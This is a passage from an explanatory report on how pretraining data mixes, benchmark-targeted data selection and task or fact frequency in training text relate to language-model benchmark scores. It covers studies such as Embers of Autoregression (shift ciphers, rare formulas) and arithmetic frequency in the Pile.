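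The team checked the result by training its own 460-million-parameter models on different mixes of data from Dolma, an open corpus. About 8 percent code was best for language tasks alone, and 15 to 25 percent was best for balancing language and code tasks. These runs test cause and effect better than the comparison of existing models, because the mix was the main thing that varied. But the models were small, and each trained on only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the length for which the team had designed the training schedule. Such small models get few answers right, so the team measured how well they predicted correct answers instead of counting correct ones.

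The same runs tested a second pattern, in which models trained on more web text did worse on TruthfulQA. As expected, accuracy fell as the share of web text rose. The finer measure also followed this pattern, except that a model trained on 50 percent web text did slightly better than one trained on 30 percent.

### Reading the mix from a model's own text

Many developers don't publish even rough percentages, so Liu and colleagues also estimated the mix from the text each model generates. They gave each model only a beginning-of-text token, then sampled each next token from the model's own probabilities. A base model that had learned its training distribution perfectly would produce web pages, code and books in roughly the same proportions as its training data. The team collected 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model and used a language model to sort them into the same categories as the published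 data.

For models whose training data mix is public, the estimated and actual shares of web text had a correlation of 0.92. A person who checked the sorting of 300 documents mostly agreed with it. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched the training data less closely.

This method avoids the problem of borrowed tokenizers, but it can miss small domains. If 0.1 percent of a model's training documents are about tax law, 10,000 samples will contain about ten of them, and a language with a tenth of that share might not appear at all. The method also suits base models better than chatbots, because chatbots have learned to write like assistants and many companies don't let customers generate text from an empty prompt.

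### Where the predictions stop applying

The 92 models differ in many ways at once. Developers who used more code may also have filtered their data better or started later, when methods had improved. Such patterns can improve predictions without showing what causes higher scores, and Liu and colleagues recommend controlled experiments before treating an association as causal.

The collection has few models above 50 billion parameters and is mostly English. The predictor works for training sets of roughly 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens, but OLMo 3 trained on nearly 6 trillion and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. A tree-based predictor can't extend a trend beyond the examples it was fitted to, so it would treat Llama 3 much like a model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The study also excludes mixture-of-experts models, even though many developers now use that design.

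Fine-tuning a base model into a product can also change which data mixes score best. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine data mixes and then fine-tuned them all on the same instruction data. For each of 20 benchmarks, they correlated the mixes' scores before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with a billion. The mixes' relative scores carried over fairly well on scientific questions and common sense. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the correlation for the smaller models was −0.31, so the mixes that looked better before fine-tuning tended to be worse after it. Each of these figures is uncertain because it rests on only nine mixes, but an evaluator of a chatbot can't assume that a prediction for the base model still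 holds.

### What code does for other abilities

Training on code affects more than programming ability, which makes it harder to match each category of data to its own test. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up from 0 to 100 percent of the data. Scores for reasoning in ordinary language were highest at 25 percent code, a relative gain of 3.4 percent over no code, and did not fall sharply until the share of code passed 75 percent. Scores for world knowledge fell steadily as the share of code rose, and were 3.4 percent lower at 25 percent code and 31 percent lower at 75 percent than with no code.

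The effect of code depended on the order of training. A model that Aryabumi and colleagues trained first on half code and half text, and then mostly on text, beat a text-only model by 8.2 percent on reasoning and 4.1 percent on world knowledge. Two developers could therefore report similar totals for code and get different effects from it. The quality of the code also mattered, as replacing 10 percent of the web code in a code-only model's training data with synthetic programming problems improved language reasoning by 9 percent.

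In experiments like these, more code usually means less of something else. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore used two designs. In the competitive design, the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code displaces language. In the additive design, the amount of language stays at 132 billion and the total grows:

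total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share of code. At 50 percent code, the model trains on 264 billion tokens. The competitive design suits a developer with a fixed budget, while the additive one shows whether code does harm even when the model loses no language data. Petty and colleagues also trained language-only models on the same larger totals, to separate the effect of code from that of longer training.

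The models had 374 million parameters. More code in the training data helped with arithmetic and with turning sentences into formal notation, such as a logical formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake". It could harm performance on grammar, word forms and facts about the world. Across the many tasks in the BigBench benchmark, more code made the results more spread out and raised scores on the best quarter of tasks. An average over all the tasks would hide much of this.

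Newer work suggests that "code" is too broad a label to explain these effects. For *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a 10-trillion-token corpus and separated standalone programs from text that mixes code with explanation, such as a worked calculation in a notebook. They trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed text in both. When they left the programs out, they filled the budget with more data from the other categories.

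The model with standalone programs was much better at programming, but scored 14.38 percent lower on mathematics on average. The effect depended heavily on difficulty:

| Mathematics benchmark | Relative change with standalone code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% |
| MATH | −22.64% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% |

Part of the reason may be that the model without programs trained on more mathematics, one of the categories that expanded. So the result shows a tradeoff under a fixed budget, and it doesn't prove that programs damage mathematical ability. Zhao and colleagues think earlier researchers found benefits for reasoning because they counted web formats and explanatory text as code. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, included Markdown and HTML.

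Mathematics data also affected programming scores. Including it raised scores on CodeForces, a set of competition problems, by 37.11 percent, but lowered scores on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does, by 17.30 percent. An evaluator who looked only at the share of code in the training data would miss both effects.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced some of the mathematical text with more structured examples, which show subgoals, separate cases or checks, while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Mathematics scores rose by an average of 17.56 percent, although the GSM8K score fell by 6.29 percent. A developer could make this change without altering the percentages in its published mix.

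The best share of code also depends on the stage of training. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) tested mixes for a later stage of 500 billion tokens, and those with 60 percent code and science clearly beat those with less. Code alone made up 30 or 40 percent of these mixes, well above Liu and colleagues' compromise, which describes pretraining as a whole. A single percentage for the entire run would hide such a shift.

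Even an exact record of what a model was trained on may not predict a skill. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied a 30 percent slice of the pretraining data and measured performance on 27 tasks. Performance on 14 of them changed detectably with the amount of training material for that task. The other 13 may need a larger change in the data, or may depend more on what the model learns elsewhere. Either way, the presence claim is unreliable for about half of these tasks, even though the experimenters controlled the data.

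### Choosing text to match the test

The relation between data and scores is much stronger when developers choose the data with the scores in mind. The researchers behind *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this openly, with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking. It works as follows:

1. Take the practice questions that come with a benchmark, and a sample of 10 million web documents.
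2. Convert each question and document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each question, rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
4. Train a small classifier to recognize the top tenth of these documents, and apply it to the whole corpus.
5. Keep the best-scoring documents, normally a tenth of all the tokens, and train a model on them.

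The researchers tested the model on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA, in two settings. In the evaluation-aware setting, they chose training text resembling those ten benchmarks, which shows how far a developer can raise scores on a known test. In the evaluation-blind setting, they chose text resembling 39 other benchmarks and adjusted nothing in response to the results. This is closer to the position of a hospital or school, whose own tasks the developer has never seen.

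They also compared both with DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter that favors text resembling instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit. The models in this table had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the ten | Average on the other 39 |
|---|---|---|
| To resemble the ten (evaluation-aware) | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To resemble the other 39 (evaluation-blind) | 65.0 | 46.4 |
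| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Without such a filter, the average score on the ten benchmarks was 63.3. Text chosen for those ten therefore raised the score by 3.2 points, and text chosen for different benchmarks raised it by 1.7, about half as much. On the other 39 benchmarks, the order reversed, so the model that scored best on the standard tests came last.

The labels apply only to the ten, which limits what this reversal shows. The second model's text was chosen to resemble the 39, so its 46.4 is itself an evaluation-aware score. DCLM-Baseline's developers had also tried out their filter on benchmarks, and the 39 come from their own test suite. Only the first model had no such help on the 39. The reversal suggests that this model's lead on the standard tests didn't extend to tests that nobody had targeted for it. It doesn't show that targeting made the model worse than an ordinary one.

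The effect is starker in models of the same size that trained on only 140 billion tokens, with text chosen for a single benchmark or for all ten:

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average on the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25 percent, so the model trained for HellaSwag had learned almost nothing that MMLU measures. All of these models were trained on ordinary web pages from the same collection.

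Contamination doesn't explain the gains. Removing documents in this collection that overlapped with the test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions.

An evaluator who uses training data to choose tests can end up reasoning in a circle. Suppose a developer selects text that resembles a benchmark, which raises the model's score on it. The evaluator finds a lot of this text in the corpus and concludes that the benchmark is a suitable test. The model then does well, which seems to confirm both the choice of test and the strength of the model, even though the developer's choice of text produced the agreement between data and score. The score may overstate how well the model would do on other tasks in the same subject.

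Testing can also become circular when developers keep whichever data gives the best benchmark scores, as the Llama 3 and OLMo 3 teams did with their mixes. An evaluator can avoid this by adding tests that played no part in choosing the data, such as the four benchmarks that OLMo 3's developers held back.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) propose a different remedy for comparisons between models in *Training on the Test Task*. The title refers to any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, even if the model never sees an actual test item. They regard this as legitimate or at least unavoidable, so they recommend giving all the models the same preparation for the test before comparing them.

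They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, and estimated each model's training computation as six times its parameters times its tokens. Then they fitted this formula:

score = *r* + *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computation used in training, and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

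Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only slightly, which left the newer models' advantage too small to distinguish from zero.

A second experiment shows that the newer models' advantage came mostly from learning the multiple-choice format. On HellaSwag and a science test called ARC, the usual method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no advantage under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did much better. This advantage disappeared after the researchers trained all the models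 on multiple-choice questions. Memorized test items couldn't explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats.

The three model families compared had different training data. Pythia trained on the Pile, which probably included few test-like questions. Llama 2 trained mostly on web text, and Qwen 1.5's developers had added instruction data. Before the extra training on test-like questions, Qwen looked clearly best and Pythia scored no better than guessing. Afterward, all three followed nearly the same curve of score against computation. From Pythia's raw results, an evaluator might have blamed the corpus for a lack of knowledge, when the model's main problem was unfamiliarity with the test.

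In the 92-model study, Liu and colleagues found that some recent models, such as Microsoft's Phi, produced more question words in their unprompted text, and that this went with higher scores on ARC. They inferred that the models had trained on questions and answers. Some of the improvement in predictions from adding data features may therefore come from practice with tests rather than knowledge of a subject.

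The adjustment changed the rankings considerably. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places, and one moved 21. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a buyer who plans to fine-tune a base model, because it is closer to how the models will perform after fine-tuning. The original score may be more relevant to someone who will use a finished model as it is. The adjustment takes computing time and requires enough practice data, which may not exist for a specialized task. Evaluators can't apply it to a closed model unless its developer allows fine-tuning.

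A newer version needs much less data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes training each model on a single benchmark example, then using the remaining questions for both reinforcement learning and the final evaluation. This made the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, agree more closely. The closer agreement suggests that the scores now depend less on familiarity with either test, though both tests could still miss abilities that matter in practice.

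### The order in which models learn skills

Data composition might affect how well a model performs without much affecting the order in which it learns skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues investigated this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), which has the same first author as the 92-model study, Emmy Liu. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining, learning simple skills before the combinations built from them.

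The team wrote 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a word, converting it to uppercase or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks, for example by turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". The team tested ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They used versions of each model saved during its first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when it first passed 80 percent accuracy on each task.

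The rank correlation between two models' orders is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across all 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81, with a low of 0.64. Copying came early in every model. Changes to letters and word forms followed, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic.

The most relevant pair is Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mix with much more code, yet their orders correlated at 0.87. The 1- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models correlated at only 0.72, despite being from the same family. In these cases, a large difference in data changed the order less than a large difference in size did.

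The agreement between models depends on how learning a skill is defined. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a given fraction of each model's own best score. They argue that this second definition is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its own low maximum early. But the fixed threshold may make the hypothesis look better supported than it is, because the team placed all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order. If two models fail the same hard tasks, their orders will seem to agree on those tasks.

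The prediction about combinations held less consistently. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 cases it came before one of them, and in three cases before both.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how a model would improve on a combined task without testing it on that task. They recorded the model's internal activity while it solved each task correctly, and found that tasks with similar activity tended to improve at similar times. For the average combined task, these predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation in accuracy during training. The method needs the model's weights and its results on other tasks, but no record of the training data.

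Evaluators can also use the shared order in which models learn tasks to decide what to test first in a new base model. If the model fails at changing word forms, there is little point in prioritizing multi-step arithmetic, whatever its corpus contained. If it succeeds at the early tasks, the evaluator can move on to the hardest ones the model might manage. So far the evidence covers only small exercises with exact answers, so a bank or a hospital can't use it to predict which of its own tasks a model will learn first.

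## GPT-4 on ciphers and arithmetic: choosing tests by how common a task is in training text

Besides measuring what percentage of a whole corpus is code or web text, an evaluator could ask how often a particular task, number or fact appears in it, and use the answer to decide what to test. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued for a similar approach and tried it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the argument concerns any model that learned by predicting text.

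### Starting from the training problem

Evaluators can't test everything a model might do, so they have to choose. Many use tests written for humans, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-4 the SAT and other exams. McCoy and colleagues object that such tests cover abilities that people and models share, and can miss weaknesses that only models have.

They suggest starting from the problem that shaped the system, and call this the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, or goal. Their example from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later. Anyone who knew this would think to test its spatial memory. In experiments, nutcrackers did better on such tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds.

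A language model's problem is to predict the next word of text from the internet, using a neural network. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this:

- **Task probability.** Models do better on tasks that appear often in internet text than on rare ones, even if the tasks are equally complex.
- **Output probability.** Models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and exact rules for finding it.
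- **Input probability.** Models sometimes do better when the question contains likely text, but this effect is weaker.

All three predictions are that one thing is harder than another, not that a model can't do something, so they support the priority claim but not the absence claim. McCoy and colleagues also left post-training out of their analysis because pretraining was much longer. Reasoning models later provided a test of whether post-training could be ignored.

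### Why probability matters in an exact task

The second prediction is the most surprising, because likelihood should be irrelevant to decoding a message or reversing a list. The explanation uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question. On the right, *P*(input | output) measures how well the answer fits the question, and *P*(output) is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. In an exact task, every answer but one has a fit of zero, so *P*(output) makes no difference. But a model's estimate of the fit is never perfect, and any uncertainty lets *P*(output) influence the result.

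For example, in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". Suppose the message contains "punagrq", and the model puts the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and the fit of "changed" at 0.05, but "changed" is 100 times likelier in a sentence about people's names and security. Multiplying fit by relative likelihood gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "changed", so the model gives "changed" a probability of 5/5.9, or 85 percent. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did decode "punagrq" as "changed". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good predictor of text should behave as if it did this calculation, not that a model carries it out.

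The same reasoning explains the effect of task probability. A model that has seen many examples of a task can estimate the fit more accurately, so it is less likely to give a probable but wrong answer.

### Shifts of 13 and 12

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. If the letters have numbers from 0 for A to 25 for Z, the rule for decoding a shift of *k* is

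original letter = (coded letter − *k*) mod 26

where "mod 26" means adding 26 if the result is negative. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". To decode the first letter, take F, which is number 5. Subtracting 13 gives −8, and adding 26 gives 18, which is S. With a shift of 12, the message becomes "Efmk tqdq". E is number 4, subtracting 12 gives −8 again, and the answer is S again.

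A shift cipher works the same way with a shift of 12 or 13, but people use a shift of 13 in online forums to hide puzzle hints and spoilers. McCoy and colleagues estimate that a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

Each model was told which shift to use, shown an example, and asked to decode 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 got at least half of the sentences right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3 percent with any other shift. Those three shifts are the most common online. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration of a shift cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

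GPT-4 scored 82 percent with a shift of 1, 76 percent with 3 and only 2 percent with 2. A shift of 13 may be easier because moving forward or backward gives the same letter, so a model can't choose the wrong direction, but this doesn't explain the differences among the other three shifts. How common a shift is doesn't fully explain the scores either, since 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.

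Other pairs of tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a formula | (9/5)*x* + 32 | 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0% |
| Forming a word from a list of words | From the first letters | 76% | From the second letters | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Writing in a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant with a different ending | 13% |

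The formula (9/5)*x* + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common on web pages, while (7/5)*x* + 31 has no special meaning. For *x* = 328, the answers are 622.4 and 490.2. GPT-4 got the first right and gave 457.6 for the second. In case the rare formula was harder only because its answers were less common numbers, McCoy and colleagues also chose inputs for each formula that produced the same answers. GPT-4 then scored 44 percent on the Celsius formula and 0 percent on the other.

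This result matters more in practice than the cipher results. A company's price list might well use a formula like (7/5)*x* + 31, and a good score on temperature conversion would have been little evidence that GPT-4 could apply it correctly.

As a check, GPT-4 sorted numbers in ascending and descending order, two tasks that are about equally common in web text. It scored 82 percent on ascending order and 80 percent on descending order.

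The scores depend on the wording of the prompt. Telling GPT-4 that (9/5)*x* + 32 converts temperatures improved its results, but so did opening the prompt with a sentence that only told it to return an answer based on an input. The comparisons between tasks are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### Likely and unlikely answers

To vary output probability, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with less likely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of the second set to make a third. GPT-4's scores on the most and least likely answers were:

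| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Each group had 100 sentences, so chance could change a score by several points but could not produce gaps this large. In the word-swapping task, unlikely answers also came with unlikely questions, so it is harder to tell which caused the drop.

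Few people need a model to produce shuffled sentences. A more realistic experiment changed one word in each sentence to a similar but less expected one, as with "chanted". GPT-4 gave the more expected sentence more often than the correct one. The same tendency would be a problem for anyone using a model to copy unusual surnames or drug names. An evaluator who tested decoding only on ordinary sentences would have missed it.

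Input probability usually had little effect. The large exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, a task that no rule can solve. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 percent of the people mentioned most often online and 23 percent of those mentioned least.

### Estimating frequency without the training data

McCoy and colleagues did not have access to GPT-4's training data, so they searched C4, a public collection of web pages. Tasks are harder to count than words because a sorted list, for example, usually appears without any mention of sorting, so they counted phrases that people use to mention each task. "In alphabetical order" appeared more than 95,000 times, about 150 times as often as "in reverse alphabetical order", which appeared 629 times. For ciphers, they searched for terms such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" and read the results to remove false matches, including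 a gene called ROT2. They estimated how likely each answer was using the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned to it.

The method assumes that C4 resembles GPT-4's training data and that people mention a task about as often as they illustrate it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are imperfect. Many lists, for instance, are alphabetical but not labeled that way. Synthetic training data could cause a bigger error. If a developer generated a million exercises with every possible shift, a shift of 12 would become common in the training data but remain rare in C4.

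### Arithmetic in a corpus anyone can search

Other researchers avoided this guesswork by testing models whose training text is public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, then asked the models to multiply or add pairs of numbers. The first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. For each first number, they calculated the average accuracy over all the questions that used it. Their main measure was the performance gap:

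Δ = accuracy for the most frequent tenth of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent tenth

After seeing two worked examples, GPT-J answered 36 percent of the multiplication questions correctly, with a gap of 77.6 points. For addition, it scored 88 percent, with a gap of 16.8 points. It scored more than 20 points higher on multiplication questions with 24 than on those with 23, even though the "rare" numbers in the study also appear millions of times in the Pile.

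Converting decades to years was an exception. With eight examples, GPT-J scored 99.6 percent, probably because the task only requires adding a zero. The frequency gap disappeared, as it must when a model gets almost everything right.

Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the differences. Their results could be due to a confounder, something that affects both frequency and accuracy. For example, small numbers and round numbers are common in text, but they are also easier to multiply, so a child might do better with 20 than with 87 regardless of how often each appears in the Pile.

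### Rare facts, and a test of cause

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did more to rule out confounding in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They studied factual questions, such as which city the poet Dante was born in. For that question, they used a program to count the documents in several training corpora that mention both Dante and Florence, and treated the count as a measure of how much the model had read about the fact. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and over 55 percent when there were 10,000.

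The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents and found that 33 percent contained the answer and another 27 percent contained some relevant information. Counting can also miss relevant text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "researching history" and "historian". A document can explain what a historian does without containing the phrase "researching history".

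Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at how well people answered the same kind of questions with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. People did best on the rare facts. This rules out badly worded or confusing questions as the main explanation, although people didn't have to remember anything because they could read the page.

The strongest evidence comes from a retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30 percent of C4, so the second model also had less training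 overall. A third model, trained after deleting the same amount of text at random, would have shown how much of the drop came from this reduction. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence of cause than a correlation.

Kandpal and colleagues also found evidence that one corpus can substitute for another. They ranked the questions by number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, including C4, the Pile and Wikipedia, and the rankings had correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in C4 is therefore probably rare in other web corpora of that time. This is reassuring for anyone testing a closed model's knowledge of facts, but it doesn't validate the counts of ciphers.

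Another way to avoid confounding is to invent a task, because researchers can then change how common the task is without changing its difficulty. *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a 2026 paper, describes adding artificial tasks to the training data of OLMo models at controlled frequencies. In one task, each token in a set has a secret value from 0 to 99, and the model has to learn which of two tokens has the lower value.

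Controlled experiments can also show when a small amount of training data has a large effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with mathematics problems. The model learned to solve problems more complex than any it had trained on, so an evaluator who looked only for memorized answers would have misunderstood this ability.

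### From common words to rare ones

Similar effects appear in tasks that need no facts or arithmetic. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested whether Pythia and Llama models could repeat a pattern of tokens. The models did better with common tokens than with rare ones, even though the rule was the same. The researchers estimated frequency from each token's place in the tokenizer's list, where common tokens tend to come first. Like other estimates from tokenizers, this one may reflect text other than the training data.

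Rare words don't always lower a model's score. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one when the words are common, rare or very rare. On one kind of passive sentence, the average score for seven base models fell from 80.4 percent with common words to 65.8 with the rarest. On sentences about causing something to happen, the average was 73.8 percent with common words and 74.1 with the rarest. The paper warns against treating drops on rare words as purely a loss of grammatical knowledge, because rare words also differ from common ones in which constructions they allow and how familiar those constructions are.

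### Newer models, reasoning and tools

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of their paper, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Four of the five models did noticeably better with a shift of 13 than with neighboring shifts. The fifth, Gemini, could hardly decode any of them. Claude 3 also did well with some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method.

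OpenAI's o1 was a harder test for the theory because it had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version on some of the same tasks. o1's accuracy on ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely.

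With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, partly because o1 found the tasks easy. The gap returned when every word in a list began with "i" and o1 had to compare later letters to sort them. It then did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse with 12 than with 13 when the answer was an unlikely one.

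When forming words, o1 was 100 percent accurate with first letters and 99.9 percent accurate with second letters, but its reasoning used far more tokens for the second letters. An evaluator who recorded only accuracy would have missed this difference. On three of the five tasks, however, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens.

Later reasoning models did better still on rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on all 25 shifts with basic instructions to reason step by step. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 98.4 percent at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4o and 44.2 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model. All the answers were common seven-letter strings, so the test didn't measure whether o3-mini still had trouble with unlikely ones. A different prompting method cut o3-mini's score to 24.6 percent, which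 Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always stop a model from favoring likely text over the correct answer. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places. It explained the method correctly but gave the first word as "ranker" instead of "rakibo". *CipherBank* (2025) found the same kind of error in chat models, whose answers often made sense as language but broke the cipher's rule. Reasoning models instead sometimes corrected themselves unnecessarily on simple tasks, such as reading a message backward.

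Tools can remove much of the difficulty. A short Python program decodes a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13, and the journal version of *Embers of Autoregression* reports an informal observation that GPT-4 seemed to do much better when it could run code. This fits the theory, because the program doesn't predict text. The model still has to write the right program and pass it the exact message, so an evaluator should test the whole system with the tools its users will have.

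Search similarly helps models with facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy improved greatly, especially on rare facts. An ordinary search program also helped, although it found the right paragraph slightly less often for rare facts. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), argues that current evaluation practices hide failures on rare cases.

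The effect of task frequency is the less durable of the two main findings. By 2024, reasoning training had nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks when the tasks were simple, but unlikely answers still caused many errors. These tests cover models up to about o3-mini, so anyone evaluating a newer model should check for both effects.

### Choosing a domain and choosing the items

One objection to all this evidence is that frequency predicts errors within a domain better than it identifies which domains to test. Razeghi and colleagues chose arithmetic before they counted how often any numbers appeared in the training data. McCoy and colleagues chose ciphers because they expected mistakes there, and hardly anyone needs a language model to decode ciphers.

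The arithmetic results support the objection. GPT-J's addition and multiplication questions used the same numbers, with the same counts in the Pile, but it scored 88 percent on one task and 36 percent on the other. The difference in difficulty between the tasks mattered more than the counts. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing tasks of similar complexity, such as shifts of 12 and 13. Nobody can match contract law and cardiology this way, so counting documents about each won't show which subject a model will make more mistakes in.

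The objection is weaker for facts, because a model must have read a fact to know it. GPT-4 knew the birthday of the singer Carrie Underwood but not that of the cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf. A sports archive could reasonably use counts from training text to decide to test a model on cyclists before footballers.

For skills, counts are most useful after someone has chosen the domain for another reason, such as the intended use. For example, a pharmacy that wants a chatbot to warn customers about drug interactions could count how often each pair of drugs appears together in a public corpus, then report separate scores for common and rare pairs. Razeghi and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between common and rare cases alongside benchmark scores, though they caution that a gap of zero wouldn't prove that a model can reason. The pharmacist would still have to decide which rare pairs are dangerous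 enough to need their own test.

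## PaLM and translation: an ability explained only by searching the corpus

The absence claim sounds safest when the missing domain is a language. Nobody can work out from English alone that the French for "yesterday" is *hier*, so a model that never saw French shouldn't be able to translate it. But it is hard to be sure that the training data contained no French.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and deliberately removing those that weren't in English. They still tested the model on translation between English and French, using prompts that contained example sentence pairs followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which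 measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 into English, which beat several systems built to learn translation without paired examples, although the best of those scored 33.5.

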